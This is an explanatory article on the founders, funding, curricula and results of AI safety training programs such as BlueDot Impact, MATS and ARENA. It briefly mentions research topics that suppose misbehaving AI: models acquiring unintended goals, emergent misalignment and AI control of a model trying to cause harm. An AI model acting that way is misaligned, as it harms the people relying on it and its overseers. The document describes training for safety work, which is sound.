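# Who founded and who runs the main AI safety training programs: BlueDot Impact, MATS, ARENA, SPAR and AI Safety Camp

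## The kinds of training program and who pays for them

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting against its makers' intentions. Technical researchers test AI models, study what goes on inside them and look for ways to control them. Others work on laws, standards and company rules. Most people who now enter the field come through a handful of courses, bootcamps and research fellowships outside any university degree. The main ones are BlueDot Impact, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) and AI Safety Camp. Students and recent graduates started nearly all of them, and the oldest began in 2018.

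Universities did not supply this training, largely because few of them had anyone to give it. Newcomers needed supervisors who already worked on the subject, and many of those people worked at companies and small nonprofits. Supervisors are still scarce. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of these programs, wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that new researchers often struggle to find mentors and early research opportunities. A doctorate also takes years, and many people in the field expect dangerous systems sooner than that. The programs also take people whom a graduate school might turn away. In its call for autumn 2026 applicants, for example, MATS (2026) welcomed technical researchers with no machine learning experience. This work is usually called field-building, which means bringing people, money and organizations into a research field rather than doing the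 research.

### What participants do

Taught courses and bootcamps cover existing material. BlueDot's students read and discuss set texts online, part-time. ARENA is a bootcamp where students work full-time on machine learning engineering for a few weeks. Students in either program normally get no stipend.

In a full-time mentored fellowship, participants (fellows) receive a stipend to do original research under an established researcher, their mentor. MATS planned its autumn 2026 cohort for the ten weeks from September 28 to December 4, mostly in Berkeley and London. It offered each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing power, and housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing budget come to roughly $30,000 per fellow over the ten weeks.

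SPAR and AI Safety Camp run part-time research projects. Their participants also work on a research question under someone more experienced, but mostly online, over a few months, alongside a job or a degree and usually without pay. Adding participants to such programs costs little, which is partly why Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, chose it (Kairos, 2026). Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round in 2026.

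People often pass from one program to another. MATS drew all five participants in its pilot from a reading course in Cambridge, England, out of which BlueDot later grew. Ryan Kidd, who was one of the five and later became co-executive director of MATS, described the pilot to Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety*: a part-time online reading group for six weeks, then research projects of about two months. The programs began in this order:

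- **2018:** AI Safety Camp.
- **2021:** the Cambridge reading groups, under the name AGI Safety Fundamentals, and the MATS pilot, under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a student and faculty group.
- **2022:** BlueDot Impact, as an organization in its own right.
- **2023:** SPAR. ARENA dates from this year at the latest, since Open Philanthropy supported it in November 2023.
- **2024:** Kairos, in the middle of the year. It took over SPAR afterwards.

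### The funders

Participants cover little or none of the cost, so the programs depend on philanthropy. Most of the money comes through Coefficient Giving, which began as a project within GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures usually supplies the money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders, reports that the staff find most grantees through their own research rather than through applications. It puts Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and gives about $1 billion as likely for 2026, though many of its figures are best guesses.

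Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors. Its staff design giving plans and recommend grants, and they directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Longview also has its own funds, but it planned to make the last grants from one of them, the Emerging Challenges Fund, in late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026).

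The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through a method it calls the S-Process. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators, called recommenders, took part in the 2025 round. For each application, a recommender specified a marginal utility function, a curve of how much good each additional dollar would do, and revised it after talking to the others. Tallinn specified a second set of curves for how far to defer to each recommender. The two sets together determined a sum for each applicant, which Tallinn could adjust at the end. The fund recommended a total of $34.3 million in that round.

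A project can win money this way even if most of the evaluators would give it none. AI Safety Camp's $200,000 in 2025 came entirely from the three recommenders on a track devoted to freedom. It got nothing from the main track, which had six recommenders, or from the fairness track. More than half of the $200,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too.

The Long-Term Future Fund was for years the place where an individual with no connections could apply for a small grant, typically between $5,000 and $200,000. It started in 2017 within the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its managers spent most of their time running organizations or doing research, on the theory that such people judge projects better than full-time grantmakers do. According to EA Funds, the centre's grantmaking arm, they made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total.

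In August 2026 the fund's managers announced that they were closing it. They explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other funders now make many similar grants, that they had other work they thought more useful, and that unusual grants caused legal trouble for the centre. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects. The other $0.9 million or so was to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin runs full-time and which also takes applications from anyone. Most of its grants should be below $150,000, so it may pay for a training program's first pilot but is unlikely to support an established program.

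### The grants

Public records of large grants are fairly complete on amounts but give few reasons. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* (2023) is typical, giving the month, the sum and a sentence on what BlueDot does. The records disagree on the size of one 2024 grant. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024) announced about $4,977,548 over two years, while Good Ventures lists the August 2024 grant at $2,468,511. Neither explains the difference. If the much larger 2025 grant replaced the second year of the 2024 grant, the total paid under the 2024 grant would be roughly the lower figure.

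MATS was not a separate legal entity in its first years, so its funder paid two host charities, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and AI Safety Support. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records a grant that still went to a host in May, while its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records one that went to MATS itself in June. For 2025, the best record is MATS's own list of donations, *Financial Transparency*. Every sum below comes from Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, except AI Safety Camp's, which comes from Jaan Tallinn.

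| Program | Date | Amount | Purpose or route | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | June 2022 | $2,009,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| BlueDot Impact | June 2023 | $388,890 | General support | Good Ventures |
| BlueDot Impact | July 2023 | $1,542,364 | General support | Good Ventures |
| BlueDot Impact | August 2024 | $2,468,511 | General support; at first $4,977,548 | Good Ventures |
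| BlueDot Impact | 2025 | $25,649,888 | General support over three years | Good Ventures |
| MATS | April 2022 | $1,008,127 | Second cohort, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Open Philanthropy |
| MATS | November 2022 | $1,538,000 | Third cohort, through AI Safety Support | Open Philanthropy |
| MATS | 2023 | $428,942 | Fourth cohort, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Open Philanthropy |
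| MATS | 2023 | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort, through AI Safety Support | Open Philanthropy |
| MATS | November 2023 | $2,641,368 | Through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Open Philanthropy |
| MATS | May 2024 | $2,381,609 | Through AI Safety Support | Open Philanthropy |
| MATS | June 2024 | $3,382,029 | Direct to MATS | Open Philanthropy |
| MATS | May to September 2025 | $20,011,710 | Four payments direct to MATS | MATS |
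| ARENA | July 2024 | $318,272 | Program support | Open Philanthropy |
| ARENA | 2025 | about $1,000,000 | Program support | Open Philanthropy |
| SPAR | August 2024 | $13,300 | Research mentorship | Good Ventures |
| Kairos | 2026 | $50,000,000 | Two years, for SPAR and other programs | Kairos |
| AI Safety Camp | 2025 | $200,000 | Includes $110,000 in matching pledges | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

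Funding jumped in 2025 and 2026. MATS's main funder spent one to two million dollars per cohort in 2022 and 2023, then gave MATS twenty million in 2025. SPAR received a grant of $13,300, and less than two years later its parent, Kairos, received $50 million, although Kairos also supports university groups, runs workshops and plans to start new organizations with the money. Kairos has about $25 million a year from its grant, and BlueDot has about $8.5 million a year. ARENA and AI Safety Camp work on a far smaller scale.

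Smaller and related programs get money from the same source. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $1,686,290 in April 2025 for the summer fellowship of PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into the field, and $6,650,000 that month for field-building at the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Also in 2025, Open Philanthropy gave $2,344,072 for ERA's AI fellowships and $1,647,005 to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that hosts several training programs. It also gave $140,382 to ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps.

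### Dependence on one funder

By MATS's own list, about 96% of the roughly $20.9 million in cash it recorded for 2025 came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. The next largest gifts were $450,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $289,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For 2026, the list includes no cash gifts, only $120,000 worth of access to OpenAI's products. The 2025 money may have been meant to last beyond that year, or the list may be out of date.

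Kidd thinks Coefficient Giving's dominance partly reflects good coverage. He told Haimes, some time after the funder changed its name in November 2025, that Longview and others try to fill the gaps it leaves but have trouble finding any. He said "it is not at all easy to find things worth funding" that Coefficient Giving has passed over, and called this a strong claim. His program depends on Coefficient Giving's money, which is a reason for some caution about his view, but running the program is also how he came to know the funders well.

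Coefficient Giving sees the gaps differently. It wrote in 2025 that when outside donors ask for advice, it can typically point them to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Good Ventures prefers not to back some of these, such as certain conservative policy groups. Others need a donor whom their audience will trust. For example, a group working on European policy benefits from European money. Neither reason applies strongly to a research fellowship or a bootcamp, so Kidd may be right about technical research and training but wrong about policy.

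The two positions are easier to reconcile if the field lacks visible projects, since good unfunded ones would then be hard to find even if many gaps remained. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. Kidd said in the same interview that many things should get funding and do not, less because money is short than because founders have no clear way to become known to the people funders consult.

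In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Jack Lewars (2026) makes the fullest published case against relying on one funder. He runs an advisory for major donors and has a small fund, and he admits the conflict of interest. He considers funding too concentrated if nobody else could become a grantee's majority funder when the main one left. MATS plainly fails this test, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have had to spend well over half of its entire round on MATS to replace what Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave in 2025. Lewars also writes that in almost all cases Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as any other funder. The bulletin's 2025 figures support this for every funder except Longview, which gave about a seventh as much as Coefficient Giving. Its forecasts for 2026 put Longview's share at about a third of Coefficient Giving's.

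Lewars argues that one program officer's decision, made under uncertainty, can settle whether an organization survives, and that the officer's blind spots become the field's. He says grantees also begin to plan around the funder, and he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think. A scandal or a loss of assets at one institution would affect the whole field at once, as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did in 2022, even though FTX's foundation provided a much smaller share of the field's funding. Haimes raised a related worry with Kidd, that MATS was choosing its mentors to suit its funder. Kidd answered that Coefficient Giving had discussed research directions with MATS in the early days but had left the choice to MATS for at least the past two and a half years, and that other funders had been pickier.

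Coefficient Giving provides much of this funding. It acknowledges that the field's philanthropy is concentrated in itself and Good Ventures, says it was slow to expand its funding of technical safety work, and would like others to correct its blind spots. Many of its top grantees want to get less than half of their money from any single source, and it has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts one for one to help them do so. In 2025, MATS got well over half of its money from a single source.

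Lewars also acknowledges real arguments for concentrating funding. New foundations would hire scarce grantmakers away from existing funders, duplicate one another's work and, at first, make worse grants. Having more funders act alone would also make it more likely that one of them backs a harmful project. He replies that a handful of large funders who compare notes would talk one another out of mistakes, a check that a lone funder lacks.

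He concedes that new foundations might hire from the same small pool of like-minded people, and this point is harder to answer because the pool is small. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but most of that money is held up because very few advisers can find and vet places to spend it.

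## Courses and bootcamps: BlueDot Impact and ARENA

BlueDot Impact says its Cambridge reading groups began with a handful of people who wanted to work on AI safety in 2021 but found no courses, no career paths and few people to talk to. Effective Altruism Cambridge, part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, ran the groups. Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, wrote the curriculum for the course, AGI Safety Fundamentals.

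Ngo's reading list started with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It then covered how such a system might acquire harmful goals, what technical remedies researchers had proposed, and how governments might respond.

### The founders of BlueDot Impact

Dewi Erwan had developed early versions of courses on several global problems, and he chose Jamie Bernardi to take over the one on AI safety. Bernardi, a physics graduate, had spent two years working on sound recognition as a machine learning engineer at a Cambridge startup. He had also worked with researchers at Oxford on a "pessimistic" learning algorithm, which expects the worst and asks a person for help when an action might cause harm. He planned to continue that research and then do a doctorate. Bernardi wrote in *Jamie Bernardi* (2023), an article for his college's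 alumni magazine, that he began running the course alongside his research in 2021, but demand grew so fast that it became his main work.

The third founder was Will Saunter, who had been at the same Cambridge college and works mainly on biosecurity, the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks. The three set up BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a seed grant from a foundation. According to its launch announcement, the team wanted an organization that could focus solely on courses. They had also been running a course on alternative proteins. They spent the months before the launch working with teaching experts on the discussion sessions, and they collected opportunities for graduates.

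Some readers of the announcement objected to the name because another BlueDot already worked in biosecurity. The founders had discussed the clash with the other BlueDot and kept the name because the people they surveyed overwhelmingly preferred it. BlueDot Impact still states on its website that it is not the Canadian company called BlueDot, which tracks infectious diseases.

Erwan is BlueDot's chief executive, as BlueDot stated on its website in 2026. MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* gives him the same title and lists him as a mentor for fellows in the San Francisco Bay Area who want to start an AI safety company or a field-building project. Bernardi ran BlueDot's AI safety courses until he left in 2024 to work on AI policy.

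Saunter is probably still at BlueDot. Saunter wrote *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* for BlueDot in October 2025, and *Will Saunter*, a profile on the people-search site Happenstance, listed Saunter as a BlueDot co-founder in May 2026. BlueDot's own 2026 staff list has one co-founder besides the chief executive. Since Bernardi has left, that should be Saunter.

### How BlueDot's courses work

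BlueDot's courses are free and online, and most of them run in two formats. In the part-time version, a student spends about five hours a week for five weeks: two or three hours of reading, then a two-hour live discussion. The groups have about eight students, and a facilitator who knows the subject leads the session. The intensive version fits the same material into five days of about five hours each. BlueDot Impact lists six courses:

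- **AGI Strategy** (25 hours) covers the incentives behind AI development, its risks and the ways to contribute. BlueDot recommends it as a starting point, and it requires no particular background.
- **Frontier AI Governance** (25 hours) deals with laws, regulatory tools and institutional reform.
- **Technical AI Safety** (30 hours) covers current safety techniques and the gaps in research. Students need to know roughly how developers train a language model.
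- **Biosecurity** (30 hours) covers pandemic prevention, detection and response, including attacks that AI could make easier.
- **Technical AI Safety Project Sprint** (30 hours) has each student make a small contribution to research or engineering, with weekly advice from an expert. Students must be able to code.
- **The Future of AI** (2 hours) is a short introduction that people take alone.

A student who wants to do a technical project therefore usually takes a reading course first and the project sprint afterwards.

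### BlueDot's growth and results

BlueDot Impact's *About us* says its first AI safety course, in 2022, had 400 participants. The Cambridge group had already run rounds of the course in 2021, before BlueDot existed. BlueDot trained 900 people in 2023, when it added governance and biosecurity courses and moved to London, and 3,500 in 2024. It began running courses monthly in 2025, and by 2026 more than 10,000 people had taken its courses. BlueDot calls all of them "trained", a broader term than "graduated".

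The organization moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. It has 20 staff, mostly there or in London, and plans to grow to 50 within a year. It says it has raised $71 million, up from the $35 million it reported earlier. Good Ventures' public grant records add up to less than half of the $71 million, so much of the money must be very recent or come from other sources.

BlueDot now also makes grants, and has awarded $12.6 million for career changes and new projects. Its staff includes one person for small, fast grants, another for career-transition grants and a "talent investing" team of two. It also runs in-person programs. The courses have partly become a way for BlueDot to find people to support. This may make its results look better, because a graduate who takes a BlueDot grant to work on safety full-time is easy to count as a success.

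BlueDot Impact's most careful account of its results, *2022 AI alignment course impact*, counts 123 graduates who were working roughly full-time on AI safety when BlueDot surveyed them in 2024, or 37% of the cohort. That percentage implies a cohort of about 330, so BlueDot probably left out some of the 400 who started.

Of the 123, 18 already worked in the field when the course began. BlueDot compared the answers that the other 105 gave in 2024 with the career plans they had stated in 2022, and estimated that 20 of them (about 6% of the full cohort) would not have been working on AI safety without the course. For the remaining 85, BlueDot claims only that the course helped them find good opportunities sooner and do better work. The estimate is BlueDot's judgment of its own course, based partly on what graduates remembered two years later, but BlueDot deserves credit for publishing a figure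 much less flattering than 37%.

BlueDot's later claims are harder to assess. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* criticizes BlueDot for publishing the claim that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without saying which roles count, how many graduates it asked or how it asked them. BlueDot also says that hundreds of its graduates now work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Some may have had those jobs before they enrolled, because BlueDot's students include technical staff at leading AI companies.

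### From Redwood's bootcamp to ARENA

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, started the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) to teach people to build and analyze neural networks, which reading courses do not do. Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's founders, led it. MLAB ran for three weeks in January 2022 and again that August and September, and participants worked in pairs through a long series of programming exercises. The following winter, Redwood held the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), in which junior researchers studied the inner workings of language models. Redwood then refocused on its own research.

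Callum McDougall founded ARENA in London. He based the curriculum on MLAB and a deep learning course by the researcher Jacob Hilton, then revised it after the first run. The second run lasted six weeks, from May 22 to June 30, 2023, in the London office that MATS used. In their report on that run, O'Rourke and McDougall called hands-on engineering experience a "massive bottleneck" for starting a career in AI safety. Some participants told them that their undergraduate courses had not covered transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

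OpenAI hired one participant for a team that tested models for dangerous capabilities, and another reached the final round for an engineering job at DeepMind. Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked ARENA to recommend people. O'Rourke and McDougall also wrote that the run had been expensive, that the chapter on training very large models relied too much on ready-made software, and that the course spent too much time on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They suspected interpretability was popular with newcomers partly because programs like theirs produced so much teaching material on it.

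In early 2024, McDougall taught throughout the third run, which had 11 participants. A new team took over for the fourth run that September: James Fox as director, Chloe Li as program lead, James Hindmarch on the curriculum and Gracie Green on operations. They tripled the number of participants to 33.

By January 2026 Hindmarch was program lead, Joly Scriven ran operations, David Quarel was head teaching assistant and Fox had become an adviser. All four had the same roles in the run that ended June 26, 2026. McDougall spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and now does similar work at Google DeepMind. He still comes back to teach at ARENA and writes some of its material.

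### What ARENA teaches

ARENA runs at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). It lasts five weeks, of which the first is optional. Most days start with a lecture, and then participants work through coding exercises in pairs. They fill in a short feedback form every evening, and an algorithm uses their answers to choose partners who work well together. ARENA pays for travel, housing and meals. In its call for the autumn 2026 run, ARENA set out one chapter a week:

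1. **Deep learning fundamentals.** Participants learn PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks, and study how a network learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors.
2. **Transformers and interpretability.** They build a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and then look for the parts of a model that carry out a particular task.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** They write programs that learn from rewards. Later exercises use the same methods to train language models, with rewards based on people's preferences or on answers that a computer can check.
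4. **Model evaluations.** They write a multiple-choice test, run it on current models with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software, and build AI agents whose abilities they can measure. An optional part covers AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.
5. **Capstone project.** They spend a week on research of their own, often by reproducing a published result and extending it.

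One exercise in the interpretability week repeats an experiment that Redwood researchers published in 2022. Participants give GPT-2 the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should continue with "Mary". They measure how strongly it predicts the right name by subtracting its score for "John" from its score for "Mary". They then run a second version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the model predicts "John".

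The next step is to copy the output of one small component, called an attention head, from the first run into the second, leave everything else alone and see how far the preference moves back toward "Mary". With *d* for the difference between the two scores, the measure is:

(*d* after copying − *d* in the second run) ÷ (*d* in the first run − *d* in the second run)

A result near 0 means the head hardly matters for this task, and a result near 1 means the head alone restores the right answer. Participants test all 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2, and only a few have a large effect. Some of these detect that one name appears twice, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. A follow-up method, path patching, shows which heads pass information to which.

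ARENA has changed its curriculum a good deal as the field has developed. It dropped the separate chapter on training at scale after the second run and added evaluations in 2024. Early in 2026 McDougall wrote a chapter on alignment science, with five sets of exercises that take a day or two each. One is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. Others cover models' written reasoning and using AI agents to investigate other models. ARENA expects techniques to become obsolete within months, and it hoped to hire a full-time content developer in 2026.

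### ARENA's results

ARENA surveys participants on or just before the first day and again on the last. It asks them to rate their skills, their teachers and their career plans, and it sorts their written answers by theme. Three of its reports, all based on these surveys, give comparable figures:

| | ARENA 4.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | September 2 to October 4, 2024 | January 5 to February 6, 2026 | May 25 to June 26, 2026 |
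| Applications | about 350 | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants at the end | 33 | 29 | 26 |
| Weeks they would have needed to learn the material alone | 10.2 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Confidence that AI safety is the right field, before and after (out of 10) | 7.7 and 8.2 | 8.3 and 8.7 | 7.4 and 8.7 |
| Held or had secured a full-time safety job | 4 | 0 | 6 |

Participants thus think that ARENA roughly halves the time they need, though the saving varies by subject. In the eighth run, they estimated that learning the reinforcement learning chapter on their own would take 3.3 weeks, but only 1.3 for evaluations, which takes a week at ARENA. One participant told ARENA that speed was not the main benefit, and that the program "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". If many others would also never have finished the material on their own, the time estimates understate ARENA's benefit.

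Participants' ratings of their own skills rose in every subject. In the eighth run, average confidence in evaluating language models went from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, and confidence in reinforcement learning from 3.0 to 6.0. People who know little about a subject often misjudge how little they know, so ARENA tried to check the first ratings by asking participants at the end whether they had been accurate. In the seventh run, about equal numbers thought they had overrated, underrated or correctly rated themselves. In the eighth, most thought they had been about right. A test at the start and the end would be better evidence, and ARENA already gives applicants a coding test.

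The job figures are weak evidence of ARENA's effect. All six participants with jobs at the end of the eighth run had received their offers before it began. ARENA discloses this but also calls the career outcomes "an exceptional return". Two other participants were in hiring processes that had started because they were at ARENA, which is better evidence. ARENA counted eight participants with confirmed offers at the end of the fifth run, in 2025, but that count included people who were continuing in an existing job.

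A survey on the last day is also too early to show where most participants end up working. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact participants again after six months, which would have been a much better test. ARENA gives no totals, but it says former participants have gone on to MATS and other research fellowships, and to engineering jobs at the UK AI Security Institute and at two nonprofits that test AI models, Apollo Research and METR.

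ARENA accepted about 6% of applicants to its eighth run. Of the 26 who finished, eight had already worked or done research in AI safety, and twelve held or were studying for doctorates. Many such people would probably have entered the field without a bootcamp.

Readers of the 2024 report asked whether the program was worth its cost. ARENA replied that it was among the most cost-effective technical programs because it selects strictly and pays no stipends. If the grant it received that July covered only the one run, the program cost about $9,600 per participant, roughly a third of what MATS budgets per fellow for the stipend and computing alone. One reader pointed out that a weekend hackathon is a much cheaper way for people to learn that AI safety doesn't suit them. Two of the 33 participants became less sure that the field suited them.

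In that 2024 survey, participants most often named meeting talented, like-minded people as the most valuable thing they gained. In 2026, participants most often named machine learning skills, followed by personal connections. Both groups rated the LISA office highly, although some in 2026 complained that it had become too crowded and noisy to concentrate. ARENA scheduled its ninth run there for October 5 to November 6, 2026, with about 30 places.

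### ML4Good and the Center for AI Safety

ML4Good runs short residential bootcamps for people at an earlier stage than ARENA's participants. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie helped start it in France in 2022 and later co-founded CeSIA, a French AI safety center, which he was directing in 2025. ML4Good has used teaching material from ARENA, so some of MLAB's approach has also reached ML4Good's students.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, offers a free online introductory course called AI Safety, Ethics, and Society. Students read a textbook by Dan Hendrycks and discuss it in small groups, much as BlueDot's students do. Hendrycks co-founded the center in 2022 and was still its executive director in 2025.

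## Full-time research fellowships: MATS and others

Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop started MATS at Stanford, before Zhang co-founded the Center for AI Safety with Hendrycks. Both had organized hackathons and summer research programs for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). In autumn 2021 they began a pilot with five participants and one mentor, Evan Hubinger, who is known for arguing that training could give a model goals its developers never intended.

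The organizers described the first stage that December in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. Each participant took a piece of existing research that Hubinger had picked, usually a forum post, and wrote an explanation and extension of it. Hubinger used the results to decide who would go on to original research with a mentor.

Ryan Kidd, who was finishing a physics doctorate in Australia, was one of the five. During the pilot, he visited the organizers in Berkeley and gave them a list of recommendations. They invited him to help run the next round. Zhang then left for the Center for AI Safety, where he was still chief operating officer when Kidd spoke to Haimes. Warlop stayed for one more program. Christian Smith, who had studied physics at Stanford and worked in operations, joined soon afterwards, and he and Kidd have led MATS since.

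Kidd, Warlop and Zhang (2022) set out the plan for the second cohort in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. Scholars, as MATS then called its fellows, would read part-time for four weeks, spend two weeks on a trial project and, if that went well, do eight weeks of research in Berkeley. They would receive $6,000 for the first two stages and $16,000 for the last. The three organizers thought mentors' time was the scarcest resource, so they would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one. One reader objected that cautious students would not commit their summer to a program if their place depended on a two-week trial. MATS now makes its offers after interviews, before the program starts.

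### Who counts as a founder

MATS calls Kidd and Smith its co-founders, although Kidd called Zhang a co-founder in the Haimes interview. These accounts probably differ because the program is older than the organization. Zhang and Warlop started the program in 2021. MATS Research, the nonprofit that now runs it, dates from 2023, according to a tax filing on Siviq, a nonprofit database. Zhang and Warlop had both left by then.

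MATS separated from Stanford between June and November 2023. Open Philanthropy described MATS as SERI's program when it funded the fourth cohort in June, but named AI Safety Support as the partner in its November grant. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handled MATS's money as its fiscal sponsor until 2024, when MATS began operating as an independent charity.

MATS has changed its full name twice but kept its initials. "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" became "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" by November 2023, which allowed for research other than theory. By May 2026 the name was "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security", as given in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of applications to five cohorts.

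### Leadership and board

Kidd and Smith were co-executive directors for most of this history. Kidd still had that title around January 2026, when Cognitive Revolution interviewed him for *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. By November 24, 2026, MATS listed Kidd as chief executive and president and Smith as chief operating officer, without giving a date or reason for the change.

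MATS may have reorganized because it grew. It reported 27 employees for 2024 and listed about 70 staff in November 2026, including heads of security and human resources. Its scientific director and head of growth were both interim, so the reorganization may not be over.

The same list ends with four people who are not staff and are almost certainly the board: Michael Aird, Abi Olvera, Connor Campbell and Buck Shlegeris. Aird's biography mentions a MATS board seat, and MATS's *Michael Aird* listed Aird as secretary in December 2025. The board had three members in 2024: Aird, Olvera, who was treasurer, and Joshua Jacobson, who was president and is no longer listed. Campbell and Shlegeris must have joined after that.

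| Board member | Other posts, November 2026 | On the board since |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Aird | AI program director, Longview Philanthropy | 2024 or earlier |
| Abi Olvera | Founder and executive director, DC Abundance | 2024 or earlier |
| Connor Campbell | Chief executive, Hadrian Biodefence; board chair, BlueDot Impact; board member, LISA | 2025 or 2026 |
| Buck Shlegeris | Chief executive, Redwood Research; board member, Alignment Research Center | 2025 or 2026 |

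In March 2023, according to The Org's page *Christian Smith*, Kidd and Smith also co-founded LISA, the London office where ARENA runs. Kidd was on LISA's board in February 2026, so both Kidd and Campbell link MATS to LISA. Campbell also links the two organizations to BlueDot.

People who know all three organizations can coordinate them easily, but they are poorly placed to question whether the field needs all three. Aird works for a funder of AI safety, and Shlegeris has been a MATS mentor. MATS's conflict-of-interest rules require anyone with a financial interest in a decision to disclose that interest and leave the room while the board decides. The board has four members, so if two had to leave, only two would vote.

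### From application to extension

Applicants to the autumn 2026 cohort first filled in a general application, which took an hour or two and was due on June 7. They chose one or more of seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. The last two tracks were new that autumn.

In the second stage, applicants chose "streams" within those tracks, each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors, and took tests specific to the track. MATS then reviewed all applications centrally. Applicants who passed took any further tests a mentor wanted, then had final interviews. Some mentors use a standard coding test. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda sets a research task of about ten hours, which Kidd considers a lot of work but extremely good at finding the right people.

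Applying to MATS can take several days. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant to the 2024 round recorded 31 hours of work. They had nine interviews in a single week, though most people had fewer.

MATS introduced the central review for summer 2026, when about 2,200 people applied. Before that, each stream reviewed its own applicants. A cohort now has about 120 fellows, so roughly one applicant in eighteen gets a place.

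In the 2025 cohort described in *Apply to MATS 8.0*, each fellow began by writing a research plan that had to explain how AI might cause a particular kind of harm and how the project would help prevent it. The program ended with a symposium where each fellow presented a poster for ten minutes. Fellows share an office, meals and housing. Each has a research manager, a MATS employee who helps with planning and problems that come up between mentor meetings.

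The autumn 2026 program was two weeks shorter than the summer one, as MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three. More than 80% of fellows usually continue into an extension of six to twelve months, so many spend closer to a year than ten weeks in MATS. The extension comes with a stipend of $7,680 a month and the same monthly computing budget. In 2024, fellows on the London extension worked at LISA, where staff started a weekly series of short talks and arranged a visit to DeepMind so that fellows could discuss their projects with its safety researchers.

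Rich, one of MATS's London research managers, went through several of the programs before joining the staff. He left a physics doctorate in 2018 to become a software engineer, took BlueDot's course in 2024 and attended ML4Good in 2025. He then studied ways to monitor AI models under Marius Hobbhahn at MATS, first in the main program and then in the extension.

### How MATS chooses mentors

Kidd chose the second cohort's mentors himself, picking researchers whose writing had influenced him or who worked around the Berkeley office he was using. The cohort had about 30 participants, and MATS then got funding for 60. Kidd began to think that choosing mentors this way was an arbitrary way to steer a young field.

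He replaced it with a committee. MATS listed the people it considered the best judges of AI safety research and asked them which researchers to approach. It invited those researchers and others to apply as mentors, then had the committee rate the applications. Kidd calls this a chain of trust, in which the experts choose the mentors and the mentors choose the fellows. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, ran the process for about a year and a half, and Juan Gil has since taken over.

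Competition among mentors has grown quickly. According to *MATS mentor selection*, 87 people applied to mentor in winter 2024–25 and asked for a total of 223 scholars, when MATS expected to have 80. For summer 2026, 275 people applied and 30 advisers reviewed the applications.

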